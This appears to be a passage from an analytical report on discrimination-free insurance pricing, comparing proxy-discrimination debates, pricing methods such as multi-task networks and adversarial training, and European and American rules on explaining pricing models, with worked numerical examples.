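Shapo concludes that a neutral factor with predictive value is lawful, whatever its effect on a protected group. He supports the first premise with the history of the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which led the states to adopt their rating laws. For the second, he cites a 1983 Florida appeals court decision. The state's insurance commissioner had tried to ban the use of sex, marital status and scholastic achievement in setting rates because they did not cause losses, and the court rejected that standard. Shapo also points out that the statutes typically forbid classifications "based on" race, which he reads as covering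 an insurer's intentions and not the consequences of its prices.

The critics start from the same bans on named factors:

1. Legislatures banned race as a rating factor because they did not want it to affect prices, even where it predicts claims.
2. A model without race as an input can still reproduce part of that effect.
3. This can happen without anyone intending it, so a supervisor can only find it by testing the prices.

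They conclude that supervisors should test for disparate impact or proxy discrimination and ask for better factors where they find it. Shapo reports an example from the chair of an NAIC working group on artificial intelligence, who argued that pricing by the age of a house may disadvantage minority communities, so a supervisor could ask the insurer to use the condition of the roof and wiring instead. Shapo replies that letting supervisors challenge any factor in this way is too subjective and would leave insurers unsure which factors they may use. If using the age of a house is socially unacceptable, a legislature can restrict it by name.

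The two-car example shows where the two sides disagree. Small cars predict higher claims, so they satisfy the insurers' second premise. The insurers' argument is consistent, but it reduces a ban on using the protected attribute d to a ban on one column of the data. The argument is strongest as a reading of statutes that say "based on" but is weakest for neural networks, because a legislature can study a single input such as the age of a house but can hardly name in advance every combination of inputs, such as diesel cars in the north.

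A test of intent has a similar gap. In 2020, staff at the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) defined proxy discrimination in a draft as "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for race or certain other attributes to disadvantage a consumer. Shapo thought no definition was necessary but found this one reasonable, and said nobody had produced evidence that insurers made such substitutions. That may be true, but it does not address the critics' third premise.

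The critics' position is weaker where they treat any difference between groups as evidence of a proxy. Comparing average premiums would flag the mileage model, even though it infers nothing about d. Shapo treats proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact and rejects both. But removing a proxy effect can widen the gap between groups, as it did with the large cars, so an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other.

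Shapo wrote in 2020 that state insurance law recognised neither concept, but this is no longer true of every state. According to Huang and Hooker, Colorado and New York now require firms to show that their pricing does not discriminate against protected groups. The test statistics these states specify correspond to proxy discrimination and to a comparison of groups after allowing for legitimate risk factors, although neither state names the criterion.

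Shapo cites a 2018 Missouri insurance department study, which concluded that higher payouts seemed to account entirely for higher rates in urban areas. Huang and Hooker, however, found that minority postal areas in Illinois paid $34 to $158 a year more for car insurance than white areas of comparable risk at all 34 insurers they examined. They used area averages and inferred ethnicity, and present the result as an illustration of their method. The Missouri finding is good evidence against the charge that insurers overcharge minority areas relative to their claims, but it does not rule out proxy discrimination, because higher payouts also account entirely for the small car's higher premium.

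## Prices that use protected data in training but not in rating

An insurer that deletes a protected attribute before training cannot separate the attribute's effect on claims from the effects of everything that correlates with it. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022), Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich proposed that the insurer first use the attribute to estimate claims and then remove it from the price. The insurer needs to know the attribute for past customers, but not for the person asking for a quote.

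### From the best estimate to the discrimination-free price

With x for the permitted information and d for the protected attribute, the discrimination-free price is:

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

The unawareness price has the same form, but its weights P(d | x) depend on the customer's other data. The weights P*(d) are the same for every customer and are usually set to each group's share of the portfolio.

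To produce a quote, the insurer runs its best-estimate model once for each value of d, as if the customer belonged to each group in turn, and averages the results using the fixed weights. Lindholm and colleagues say this works with any reasonable pricing model and doesn't require the insurer to measure proxy discrimination first. They name a 2011 article by the economists Pope and Sydnor, on anti-discrimination policies in statistical profiling, as a precursor.

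In the two-car example, the best-estimate model gives 200 for d = 1 and 100 for d = 0, whichever car the customer drives. Half the customers belong to each group, so insuring either car now costs 150. The next table shows how far the prices are from the best estimate.

| Customer | Share of portfolio | Squared gap, d deleted | Squared gap, discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, small car | 40% | 400 | 2,500 |
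| d = 1, large car | 10% | 6,400 | 2,500 |
| d = 0, small car | 10% | 6,400 | 2,500 |
| d = 0, large car | 40% | 400 | 2,500 |
| Average | | 1,600 | 2,500 |

Customers with d = 0 and a small car, whom the proxy effect hurt most, now overpay by 50 instead of 80. The error grows from 20 to 50 for the 80% of customers who drive the car typical of their group.

If only one insurer adopts the method, the larger error also exposes it to adverse selection. A competitor that just deletes d can offer large-car owners 120, which covers their average claims. That would leave the first insurer with the small-car owners, who pay 150 but claim 180 on average.

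### Why the groups can still pay different amounts

Both groups pay 150 in this example only because the car has no effect on claims. Suppose instead that a large car adds 60 to anyone's expected claims.

| | Small car | Large car | Average for d = 1 | Average for d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, d = 1 | 200 | 260 | 212 | |
| Best estimate, d = 0 | 100 | 160 | | 148 |
| Price with d deleted | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
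| Discrimination-free price | 150 | 210 | 162 | 198 |

Deleting d happens to produce demographic parity here because the proxy effect of −60 cancels the real effect of +60. The discrimination-free price restores the real effect, which breaks parity. The group with average claims of 148 pays 198, and the group with average claims of 212 pays 162.

As in the earlier example with repair costs, only the difference between the cars is exactly right.

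### The balance correction

In both versions of the example so far, total premiums match total claims. This is because the effects of d and of the car simply add up. Suppose instead that a large car doubles expected claims, to 400 for d = 1 and 200 for d = 0. The discrimination-free prices are 150 for a small car and 300 for a large one, or 225 on average. Average claims are only 210:

0.4 × 200 + 0.1 × 400 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 210

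The fixed weights treat car size and group as unrelated, so the most expensive combination, d = 1 with a large car, counts as 25% of the portfolio when its actual share is 10%. The insurer would collect 7% too much. If customers with d = 1 owned most of the large cars, average claims would be 240 and the insurer would lose 15 per policy at the same prices, which is a solvency problem.

The insurer therefore needs a balance correction, an adjustment that makes total premiums equal total expected claims again. It can multiply every price by 210 ÷ 225, which gives 140 and 280. It can also subtract 15 from every price, which gives 135 and 285, but then a large car costs 2.11 times as much to insure as a small one, although the larger size only doubles the claims.

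A third method is to change the weights. Lindholm and colleagues mention that choosing a P* other than the portfolio shares can make the prices unbiased. Here, a weight of 40% for d = 1 gives prices of 140 and 280, the same as multiplying. The two methods agree because of the doubling in this example, and they do not agree in general. None of the three corrections depends on the individual customer, so all of them keep the price free of proxy discrimination within the given portfolio.

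### A network with one price for each group

An ordinary neural network for the best-estimate price takes both x and d as inputs, so it can learn only from policies with a known value of d (a label). An insurer with labels for a tenth of its customers would have to ignore the claims of the other nine tenths. Lindholm and colleagues designed a network that avoids this waste in two stages.

The first change is to remove d from the inputs. Only the permitted information x enters the network, and the hidden layers turn it into a set of hidden units z(x). The last layer then has a separate set of weights for every protected group, so one pass through the network gives a whole list of prices:

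μ(x, d₁) = exp(β₁ · z(x)), …, μ(x, d_K) = exp(β_K · z(x))

The model outputs K prices, one for each group. During training, the procedure uses the customer's group label to select the price it compares with their claims. For a customer in group 2, it adjusts the second price and leaves the last-layer weights for the other prices unchanged. A continuous attribute, such as age, must first be divided into bands. After training, the insurer can quote without the customer's label by averaging the K prices with the fixed averaging weights.

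The second change adds another task, in which a parallel network, also fed only with x, estimates the probability p_k(x) that the customer belongs to each group k. The average of the K prices, weighted by these probabilities, is the unawareness price.

The training procedure minimises the sum of three errors:

1. the error of the price for the customer's own group, if the label is known
2. the error of the predicted group, if the label is known
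3. the error of the unawareness price, for every customer

The third error lets unlabelled customers contribute. Suppose a small-car owner without a label has a claim. The network's two prices are 200 and 100, and its group probabilities are 80% and 20%, so the procedure compares the claim with 180. If 180 is too low, the procedure raises both group prices, pushing the first four times as hard as the second. The customer's quote is still 150, because the quote uses the fixed weights.

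Unlike an ordinary network, this one has an explicit estimate of d among its outputs, so a programmer could connect the wrong output to the quoting system and give the customer the unawareness price of 180.

### Results with complete and missing labels

Lindholm and colleagues first tested the design on 100,000 simulated health insurance policies. Sex was the protected attribute, and age and smoking were the permitted inputs. Women made up 45% of the customers and 80% of the smokers, so smoking strongly predicted sex. In the true model, the unawareness price for smokers was therefore close to women's expected claims, and the price for non-smokers was close to men's. Smokers also had somewhat more claims regardless of sex, and the discrimination-free price still reflected that difference.

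A formula generated the claims, so the researchers could compare every estimate with the true value. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals half the Poisson deviance with the true claim frequency in place of the observed claims. It is zero for a perfect model. The figures below are in thousandths.

| Network, all labels known | Error of the best-estimate price | Error of the discrimination-free price |
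|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with sex as an input | 0.220 | 0.175 |
| One output per group | 0.257 | 0.189 |
| Multi-task | 0.282 | 0.232 |

With complete labels, the new design therefore has slightly larger errors, although a standard tree-based model did worse than all three networks, with 0.517 for the best-estimate price. These differences are small compared with the accuracy lost through the restriction itself. The true discrimination-free price has a divergence of 7.89 from the true best estimate, and the true unawareness price has one of 6.32.

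The researchers then deleted labels at random. They trained the ordinary network on only the labelled policies and the multi-task network on all policies. When fewer than half the policies had labels, the multi-task network estimated discrimination-free prices more accurately, and its error rose only mildly as more labels were deleted.

Real customers do not withhold information at random. In a further test, the researchers started with 70% of all labels missing, then removed more among smokers aged 45 or under, about 80% of whom were women.

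| Labels missing among young smokers | Error, ordinary network | Error, multi-task network | Women among labelled policies | Women, multi-task estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.553 | 0.304 | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| 80% | 0.815 | 0.370 | 42.4% | 45.0% |
| 90% | 0.931 | 0.375 | 40.3% | 44.9% |

The last two columns matter because the insurer needs the share of women for its fixed weights. A simple count of the labelled policies becomes less and less accurate, while the multi-task network recovers almost exactly the true 45% by averaging its group probabilities over all customers. The comparison of errors is a little unfair to the ordinary network because it had to use the biased count, but the researchers report the same conclusion when both networks use that count.

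This test is encouraging but fairly mild, because whether a label was missing depended only on age and smoking, which were both inputs to the network. If women who expect high claims are the ones who refuse to answer, the labelled women are unrepresentative in a way that x does not capture, and the method has no obvious way to correct for this.

The second dataset was the real motor portfolio with five ethnic groups described earlier. With all the labels available, discrimination-free and unawareness prices differed by less than 5% for most policies, but by more for a substantial number. The researchers then deleted 10%, 50% or 90% of the labels at random. With 10% deleted, the ordinary network came closer than the multi-task network to the prices calculated from complete data. The multi-task network came marginally closer with 50% deleted and far closer with 90% deleted. In all three cases,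 the multi-task network predicted the claims of unseen policies at least as well as the ordinary network.

The size of the smallest group helps to explain this. It had 965 claims in the complete data, so a 10% sample contains only about 97. The ordinary network overfitted such small samples, with lower errors than the multi-task network on the training policies but higher errors on new ones. Unlabelled policies help with this shortage, but not when a group is rare in the portfolio itself. An insurer with hardly any elderly female smokers has little evidence about their claims, with or without labels.

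### Labels with deliberate noise

The multi-task network still requires someone to hold true labels for some customers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* relaxes this requirement by having a trusted third party hold only a randomly altered version of each label. The insurer holds the claims and the permitted data. It sends its data to the third party, optionally after transforming it with a neural network, and the third party trains the model and returns the prices.

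The alteration follows a survey technique from 1965 called randomised response. With two groups, each recorded label is true with probability π and false otherwise. Nobody can then be sure of an individual's group, but the averages are recoverable. Take the two-car portfolio again, with half the customers in each group and π = 0.9. Of the customers recorded as d = 1, 90% really have d = 1, so their average claims are 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190. Those recorded as d = 0 average 110. With a for the true average of the first group and b for that of the second, the third party solves two equations:

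0.9a + 0.1b = 190

0.1a + 0.9b = 110

The solution is a = 200 and b = 100. The noise shrank the difference between the groups from 100 to 80, and dividing by 2π − 1 = 0.8 restores it. But the division also enlarges any random error in the noisy difference.

| Probability that a label is true | Observed difference | Factor that enlarges random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 1.67 |
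| 0.7 | 40 | 2.50 |

The paper's simulation with 5,000 policies shows the same pattern. Accuracy fell slightly from π = 0.9 to 0.8 and clearly more from 0.8 to 0.7. Stronger privacy therefore requires more data. Tests on a real American health dataset gave similar results, but its 1,338 records are too few to establish how the method would perform for a large insurer.

The third party may not know π, for example if the noise comes from mistakes in self-reported data. The paper's solution is to find a type of customer who certainly belongs to one group. If everyone of that type has d = 1, the share of them recorded as d = 1 equals π. This is the weakest part of the method, because such a type may not exist. In the two-car portfolio, the best candidates are small-car owners, of whom 80% have d = 1. The share recorded as d = 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The third party would take π to be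 0.74 and estimate the difference between the groups at 80 ÷ 0.48 = 167 instead of 100.

Underestimating π does more harm than overestimating it, both in the paper's theory and in its experiments. On the health data, the estimate was too low at all three noise levels. An insurer that plans to use this method should therefore choose and record the noise level itself.

### Prices that do not react to the protected attribute

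Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, also use the protected attribute to model claims, but they define fairness by how sensitive the premium is to small changes in the attribute's values. They search for the probability distribution closest to the real one in KL divergence under which this sensitivity is zero.

Their method adds the ability to handle premiums that include a loading for very bad outcomes as well as the expected claims, and to treat several protected attributes together. Their simulated motor portfolio shows that treating several attributes together is harder than it sounds.

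| Premium made insensitive to | Sensitivity to sex | Sensitivity to marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.69 | 1.39 |
| Sex | 0 | 1.65 |
| Marital status | 1.89 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise with equal weights | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Removing the sensitivity to one attribute increased the sensitivity to the other. With too many protected attributes, there may be no distribution that removes all the sensitivities. The compromise in the last row is meant for such cases and combines separate solutions for each attribute into one distribution.

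Miao and Pesenti require expected claims, given the permitted information, to stay at their original level, which is the unawareness price. An insurer that charges only expected claims would still charge 180 to insure the small car and 120 to insure the large one. The method therefore does not replace the discrimination-free price, and Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future research.

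The sensitivity of a categorical attribute also depends on the numbers assigned to its categories. For expected claims, the sensitivity is the average of d multiplied by the effect of one unit of d. If the groups are coded as 0 and 1, claims in the two-car example are 100 + 100d, and the small car's sensitivity is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If they are coded as −1 and 1, the same claims are 150 + 50d, and the sensitivity is 0.6 × 50 = 30. An insurer could therefore report either figure for the same tariff.

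### Life and long-term care insurance

A motor policy has one expected cost for the coming year, which the insurer can average over the protected attribute d. A long-term care policy pays while the customer is disabled, perhaps decades later, so its price depends on the yearly chances of becoming disabled, recovering and dying. In *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026) average each of these rates over d and then calculate the premium from the results. To do this, they fit a separate claim-frequency model to each kind of transition, with time at risk as the exposure.

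The data contain one row for each year a person is observed, so fixed weights computed from the rows would count people who live longer more heavily. Lim and colleagues instead take the weights from the list of policies, where everyone counts once.

They tested the method on an American survey of people aged 50 and over, using GLMs and an invented policy that pays $1 for each year of disability. Race was the third most important predictor of the transitions, after age and education. Deleting race narrowed the gap between racial groups' average premiums, and averaging it out narrowed the gap between Black and White customers further. The gap between White customers and those of other races hardly changed, which suggests that the permitted factors were weaker proxies for that difference. Whether the gap narrows depends on the data, and the large-car example shows that the method does not guarantee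 it.

Averaging the rates also gives a different result from averaging the premiums. If the yearly chance of survival is 90% in one group and 70% in the other, the two-year chances are 81% and 49%, or 65% on average. The averaged yearly rate of 80% gives a two-year chance of 64%. The difference grows over longer periods, so an insurer with long contracts should check the balance of the final premiums as well as the rates.

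### Adversarial training

Some legislatures may want the groups' prices to have the same distribution, which the discrimination-free price does not provide. Adversarial training aims at this goal directly. One part of the network turns the permitted data into an intermediate summary, a second part calculates the price from the summary, and a third part, the adversary, tries to guess the protected attribute from it. Training alternates between improving the adversary's guesses and changing the summary so that the guesses fail while the price stays accurate. The quantity that the pricing parts minimise is:

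pricing error − α × adversary's error

A larger α puts more emphasis on hiding the attribute. If the summary contains no information about d, the adversary can do no better than chance, the price cannot depend on d, and demographic parity holds. Lim and colleagues warn that in practice full parity often reduces accuracy by an unacceptable amount, so α is a compromise between the two. In the example where a large car adds 60, parity would require the network to ignore the car, and owners of small cars would subsidize owners of large ones.

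In *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022), Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki argue that standard adversarial methods do not suit insurance. Insurers often condense the customer's address and vehicle into separate risk scores before they fit the main model. If the adversary works only on the main model, it may have to suppress a whole score because part of it reveals the protected attribute, which also removes useful information about risk. They therefore train the scores and the final price together, so that the network can remove the unwanted part of each score and keep the rest.

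Another goal is equalised odds, which requires prices to be independent of the protected attribute among customers with the same actual claims. With age as the protected attribute, equalised odds allows young drivers to pay more on average if they have more claims, whereas demographic parity does not. Equalised odds is difficult to use in insurance because one year's claims are mostly chance, so customers with the same claims can have very different risks.

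For long-term insurance, Lim and colleagues propose one summary and one adversary, shared by all the transition rates. They leave age out of the summary, so parity holds among customers of the same age but not across the whole portfolio.

### Holding data the insurer may not price on

All these methods require somebody to record people's ethnicity in order to stop a model from inferring it, which Lindholm and colleagues call "an apparent paradox". Customers may reasonably distrust an insurer that asks for their ethnicity and promises not to use it against them. An insurer that never collects the data also avoids the risk that they leak or that a later manager uses them for another purpose.

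The reply is that customers are still exposed to the proxy effect when the insurer lacks protected data, and the insurer cannot detect it. The objection is therefore much stronger against the insurer holding a large file of true labels than against the requirement to use protected data in training. The multi-task network and the noisy labels both reduce the protected information the insurer has to hold.

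Training these models still requires someone to collect protected data. Lindholm and colleagues suggest discounts for customers who disclose this information, and acknowledge that the customers who accept may be unrepresentative. Such a discount also means that the people who most fear discrimination would pay more to keep their information private. A survey that uses randomised questions can estimate each group's share of the portfolio without revealing individual answers. Those shares supply the fixed weights, but the survey alone does not give each group's claims costs.

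In the European Union, the legal position depends on the attribute. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others, but not to data on sex or age. An insurer that wants a discrimination-free price with respect to sex usually has the data already and needs only an ordinary legal basis for using them. The remaining doubt, mentioned earlier, is whether the unisex rule allows a pricing model to train on sex at all.

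To process data on ethnicity, the insurer needs an exception from the special protection. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias. Pricing systems for life and health insurance count as high-risk, but those for motor and home insurance do not. The 2026 amendment extends the exception to other AI systems and to companies that use a system they did not develop, so a motor insurer can now invoke it too. The insurer must still show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, restrict access to the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

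This permission covers work on bias and does not make ethnicity a lawful rating factor. An insurer can rely on it most safely to calculate discrimination-free prices for comparison with its existing tariff. The wording does not clearly settle whether the insurer may also use the same ethnicity labels to train the model that sets its actual prices. One can argue that it may, because averaging out the protected attribute corrects bias. However, the labels also help to estimate the claims costs behind every price, which goes beyond correcting an existing model.

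Even on the generous reading, the duty to delete the data makes it harder to refit models. Insurers do this regularly as claims costs change, and each refit of a multi-task network needs labels. An insurer that has deleted the old labels would have to ask its customers for them again.

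## What regulators expect an insurer to explain

Removing a proxy effect does not make a price easier to explain. In the two-car example, the owner of a small car pays 150, the average of an estimate for their own group and an estimate for a group they do not belong to. If a neural network produced both estimates, nobody can read the reasons for them from its weights. European and American rules call for explanations, but they use the word for three different things:

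- An explanation of the model tells a supervisor or auditor how the whole system turns inputs into prices.
- An explanation of a price tells one customer why they pay what they pay.
- A justification of an input shows that it has a real connection with expected claims or expenses.

A model can provide one of these and lack another.

| Model | Explanation of the model | Explanation of a price | Justification of the inputs |
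|---|---|---|---|
| GLM with age, car and mileage | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| The same GLM, plus the hour at which the customer asked for a quote | Easy | Easy | Doubtful |
| Neural network with age, car and mileage | Hard | Possible | Easy |

### European insurance law and the AI Act

The most detailed European guidance for motor and home insurance is the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, which the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) wrote for national supervisors in August 2025. The opinion interprets existing law, which already requires insurers to give customers comprehensible information and keep orderly records, and it adds no new requirements. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get "a global and comprehensive explanation" of how an AI system works. A customer who asks should learn in simple language how the system influenced a decision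 that materially affects them. How much an insurer has to do depends on the system's likely impact.

An insurer can meet EIOPA's expectations on explainability in several ways. It can use an algorithm that people can understand directly, or use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. It can also apply post-hoc tools to a complex model if it documents the tools' assumptions and limitations. Where a full explanation is impossible and no suitable alternative exists, as EIOPA says can happen with systems that process images, video or text, the insurer can compensate with more human oversight and better data governance. A motor insurer could hardly rely on this exception, because a GLM is usually a suitable alternative.

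An annex contains a documentation template for higher-risk uses, taken from a 2021 report by an EIOPA stakeholder group. It is an illustration, not a binding form. These entries matter most for a pricing network:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | Every variable with its range of values; for constructed variables, how the insurer built them and why |
| Technical choices | Why the insurer chose this algorithm over others, the model's constraints, and any trade-off with explainability |
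| Code and data | The code; for high-impact uses also the training data, the settings and the random seeds |
| Model performance | How the insurer measures performance, what level is good enough, and when it retrains |

The random seeds are included because a second training run with different seeds can produce different weights. With these records, an auditor could rebuild the network and confirm that a forbidden column was not among its inputs. But under the template, insurers give a purpose only for constructed variables, so an insurer could fill in every row without saying why the colour of a car should affect claims.

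The opinion does not cover systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. In insurance, these are only the systems that assess or price individuals for life and health cover. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include private long-term care insurance, accident and sickness cover, and life policies that repay a loan if the borrower dies in this category. One example is a system that predicts a risk group's yearly medical costs and adds expenses and a profit margin to get the premium. A system that helps design life insurance products is not high-risk if it does not assess or price individual cases.

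The duties for this class were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. If a routine refit does not count as a substantial modification, an insurer could keep refitting an existing model without coming under the duties. Until December 2027, a life insurer's pricing network falls under neither EIOPA's opinion nor the Act's high-risk duties, but the insurance laws behind the opinion still apply to it.

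A GLM may fall outside the Act altogether. EIOPA quotes Commission guidance that the definition of an AI system excludes systems which merely speed up or approximate established methods, such as linear or logistic regression. This gives life and health insurers a reason to keep a GLM even where a neural network would predict somewhat better. They must still explain the GLM, since insurance law requires proportionate governance of any mathematical model.

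### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

Data-protection law covers all types of insurance. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects.

The leading case on this right, C-203/22, concerns credit, not insurance. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and disclosed a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

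In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula and each factor's value. That would help another expert check the score, but a customer might understand none of it. For the same reason, a GLM tariff that fully satisfies a supervisor may not be an adequate explanation for the customer.

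The Court suggested that a national court could find a simpler explanation sufficient, one that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is involved is incompatible with the GDPR.

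It is less certain how far the ruling applies to insurance. A website that quotes a motor premium without human involvement makes an automated decision, but the effect on the customer must also be significant for the ruling to apply. Refusing compulsory cover would probably qualify, but a 5% surcharge might not.

### Linking an input to expected losses

American supervisors put more emphasis on the inputs. In a draft manual for model reviews, the NAIC (2025) reprints its white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, which it adopted in 2021. The paper advises state regulators to determine whether each input and the resulting rating factor are related to expected differences in losses or expenses. It also advises them to understand how the insurer built the model and to review how the insurer can explain large premium changes to individual consumers. The white paper is guidance and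 does not change any state's law.

An insurer can support such a relationship with an intuitive reason or demonstrate it with data. The dispute is over whether data alone are enough. NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, objected in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that a draft of the white paper told regulators to require causation or intuitiveness for every rating factor, a requirement it said had no basis in law. The adopted principle requires only a relationship. But the white paper also warns that having so much data available can lead insurers to choose inputs with a spurious correlation, so a regulator has good grounds to ask for more than a single strong statistic.

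The hour of the quote is a useful example. Suppose 10,000 customers asked for quotes between midnight and 5 a.m. and made 1,200 claims in a year, a frequency of 12%, compared with 6% for everybody else. At 6%, the night-time group would have made 600 claims, and chance would rarely move this number by more than 50. If the insurer tried 1,000 candidate variables, however, about 50 useless ones would pass a conventional 5% significance test, so it should repeat the comparison on a later year's data. If the difference persists, the relationship is demonstrable, but nobody knows the reason for it.

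Shapo defends a reading of state law in which correlation is enough, which would allow the insurer to use the hour when a customer requests a quote. A regulator who wants an intuitive link would refuse. The practical reason to refuse is that an insurer that does not know why a variable works cannot tell when it will stop working. Once customers learn about the surcharge, they can request quotes at noon, and the hour no longer identifies the same people. The hour might also be a proxy for a disability that disrupts sleep.

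The insurer can look for the reason. Suppose it finds that people who regularly drive at night have a claim frequency of 14% and others 4%, whatever hour they ask for a quote. Night drivers make up 80% of those who ask at night and 20% of the rest, which fully explains the two groups' claim frequencies of 12% and 6%. The insurer should then replace the hour with night driving, which predicts claims better and is easy to justify. If it finds no such factor, the statistical evidence is still valid, but it is a weak basis for a surcharge that customers can avoid without changing how they drive.

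A variable can also have an obvious link to risk but be measured at the wrong level. Task force papers from the NAIC (2024) call it inappropriate to rate households on dog ownership in their geographical area. Households differ, so the insurer should ask each one whether it has a dog, even if area figures are easier to get.

### Partial dependence and Shapley values

Post-hoc tools try to explain a model without opening it. They change its inputs and record what happens to the price. Suppose a network prices four equally common types of customer like this:

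| | Ordinary car | Powerful car |
|---|---|---|
| Older driver | 200 | 260 |
| Young driver | 300 | 600 |

The average price is 340. Partial dependence shows how the average changes with one input. To calculate it for age, the insurer sets every customer's age to "young", leaves their cars unchanged and averages the network's prices. The result is (300 + 600) ÷ 2 = 450. With everyone's age set to "older", it is 230. Being young rather than older therefore adds 220 to the price on average.

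Yet no customer's price would change by 220, because youth adds 100 for an ordinary car and 340 for a powerful one. Partial dependence does not show this interaction. In the earlier Californian example, where factors A and B together moved every price by 20%, partial dependence would show no effect for either.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, explain one customer's price by giving each input a share of the gap between that price and the average price. For the young driver with the powerful car, the gap is 600 − 340 = 260. The calculation reveals the customer's inputs one at a time, averages over those not yet revealed, and measures how much the price changes at each step. These changes depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so each input's share is its average change over all possible orders.

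| Order | Effect of age | Effect of car |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 340 → 450: +110 | 450 → 600: +150 |
| Car first | 430 → 600: +170 | 340 → 430: +90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +140 | +120 |

The two values add up to 260, as they should. Twenty inputs can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so insurers use faster methods, usually from a family called SHAP.

Switching to an ordinary car would save the driver 300, not the 120 that the driver might infer from the table. The Shapley value compares the customer with the portfolio average, not with the same customer in a different car.

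Both tools can also depend on combinations that hardly exist. If the insurer had almost no young customers with powerful cars, the price of 600 would be mostly guesswork, but partial dependence would still use it to calculate the effect of youth. LIME, another tool that EIOPA mentions, can have the same problem. It fits a simple model to the network's prices for slightly altered versions of one customer, and these versions may combine facts that do not occur together.

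None of these tools justifies an input. In the first two-car example, where the insurer has deleted the protected attribute, a small car costs 180 to insure and the average is 150, so the car's Shapley value is +30. This describes the model correctly, but it does not show that the whole 30 comes from an inference about the protected attribute. An insurer can also manipulate post-hoc explanations, which is a problem for any supervisor who relies on them.

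### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the customer's data that would lead to a different result. For the young driver, it could be that the price would be 300 with an ordinary car. This is close to what the Court suggested in C-203/22. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, set three requirements for such explanations in insurance:

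- Validity: the model predicts a result within the target after the change.
- Actionability: the change involves only things the customer can control, so not their age.
- Reliability: the actual claims are also likely to meet the target, not just the prediction.

To test reliability, they use conformal prediction. They train a model on 60% of the data and use another 30% to measure how far its predictions are from the actual outcomes. They use these errors to build a range around each new prediction that should contain the actual outcome 80% of the time. The range is wider where the model tends to make larger errors. A recommendation passes only if the upper end of its range is within the target.

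A test of this method used 98,058 synthetic policies that imitate a Canadian telematics programme. One high-risk driver had a predicted claim frequency of 22%, and the target was 20%.

| Recommended change | Predicted frequency | Upper end of range | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 39% | |
| Stop extreme acceleration | 18% | 35% | No |
| Stop extreme acceleration and braking | 12% | 24% | No |
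| Stop extreme braking and avoid the rush hour | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| Stop both and drive in the morning rush hour instead of the evening one | 7% | 18% | Yes |

Across four techniques for finding recommendations for 1,000 test drivers, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations were reliable. The reliable ones required 2.7 changes on average, compared with 1.4 without the reliability requirement, and reduced the predicted frequency by 61% instead of 26%. Part of the larger reduction follows from the method, since the upper end of the range can meet the target only if the prediction is well below the target.

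The second dataset contained 57,832 real flood insurance claims from Florida, and the model predicted damage as a share of the insured value. For one building, it predicted 0.46, and the target was about 0.41. Moving some of the contents to an upper floor lowered the prediction to 0.31, but the upper end of the range was 0.56. Elevating the building as well lowered the prediction to 0.27 and the upper end to 0.52. The predictions were so uncertain that no recommendation could meet the strict requirement, so the researchers used the recommendations with the lowest upper ends instead.

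Some of the flood advice is hard to believe. The model predicted less benefit from elevating the building than from moving its contents, perhaps because only 14% of the buildings in the training data were elevated. The advice to another owner was to turn a crawlspace into a finished basement and move some belongings upstairs, although finishing a basement is not a normal way to protect a building from flooding. The model probably reflects which kinds of buildings had smaller losses, not what would happen if an owner rebuilt one. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that their method does not test for causes. Such advice can still help the insurer find a weakness in the model before customers follow the advice.

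The reliability requirement is a sensible warning against bad advice, but it gives less assurance than the 80% suggests. It guarantees that at most 20% of all customers both pass the test and have an outcome above the target. If half of all customers pass, at least 60% of those must meet the target. If only a fifth pass, the guarantee would hold even if all of them missed it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the particular recommendation the search selects.

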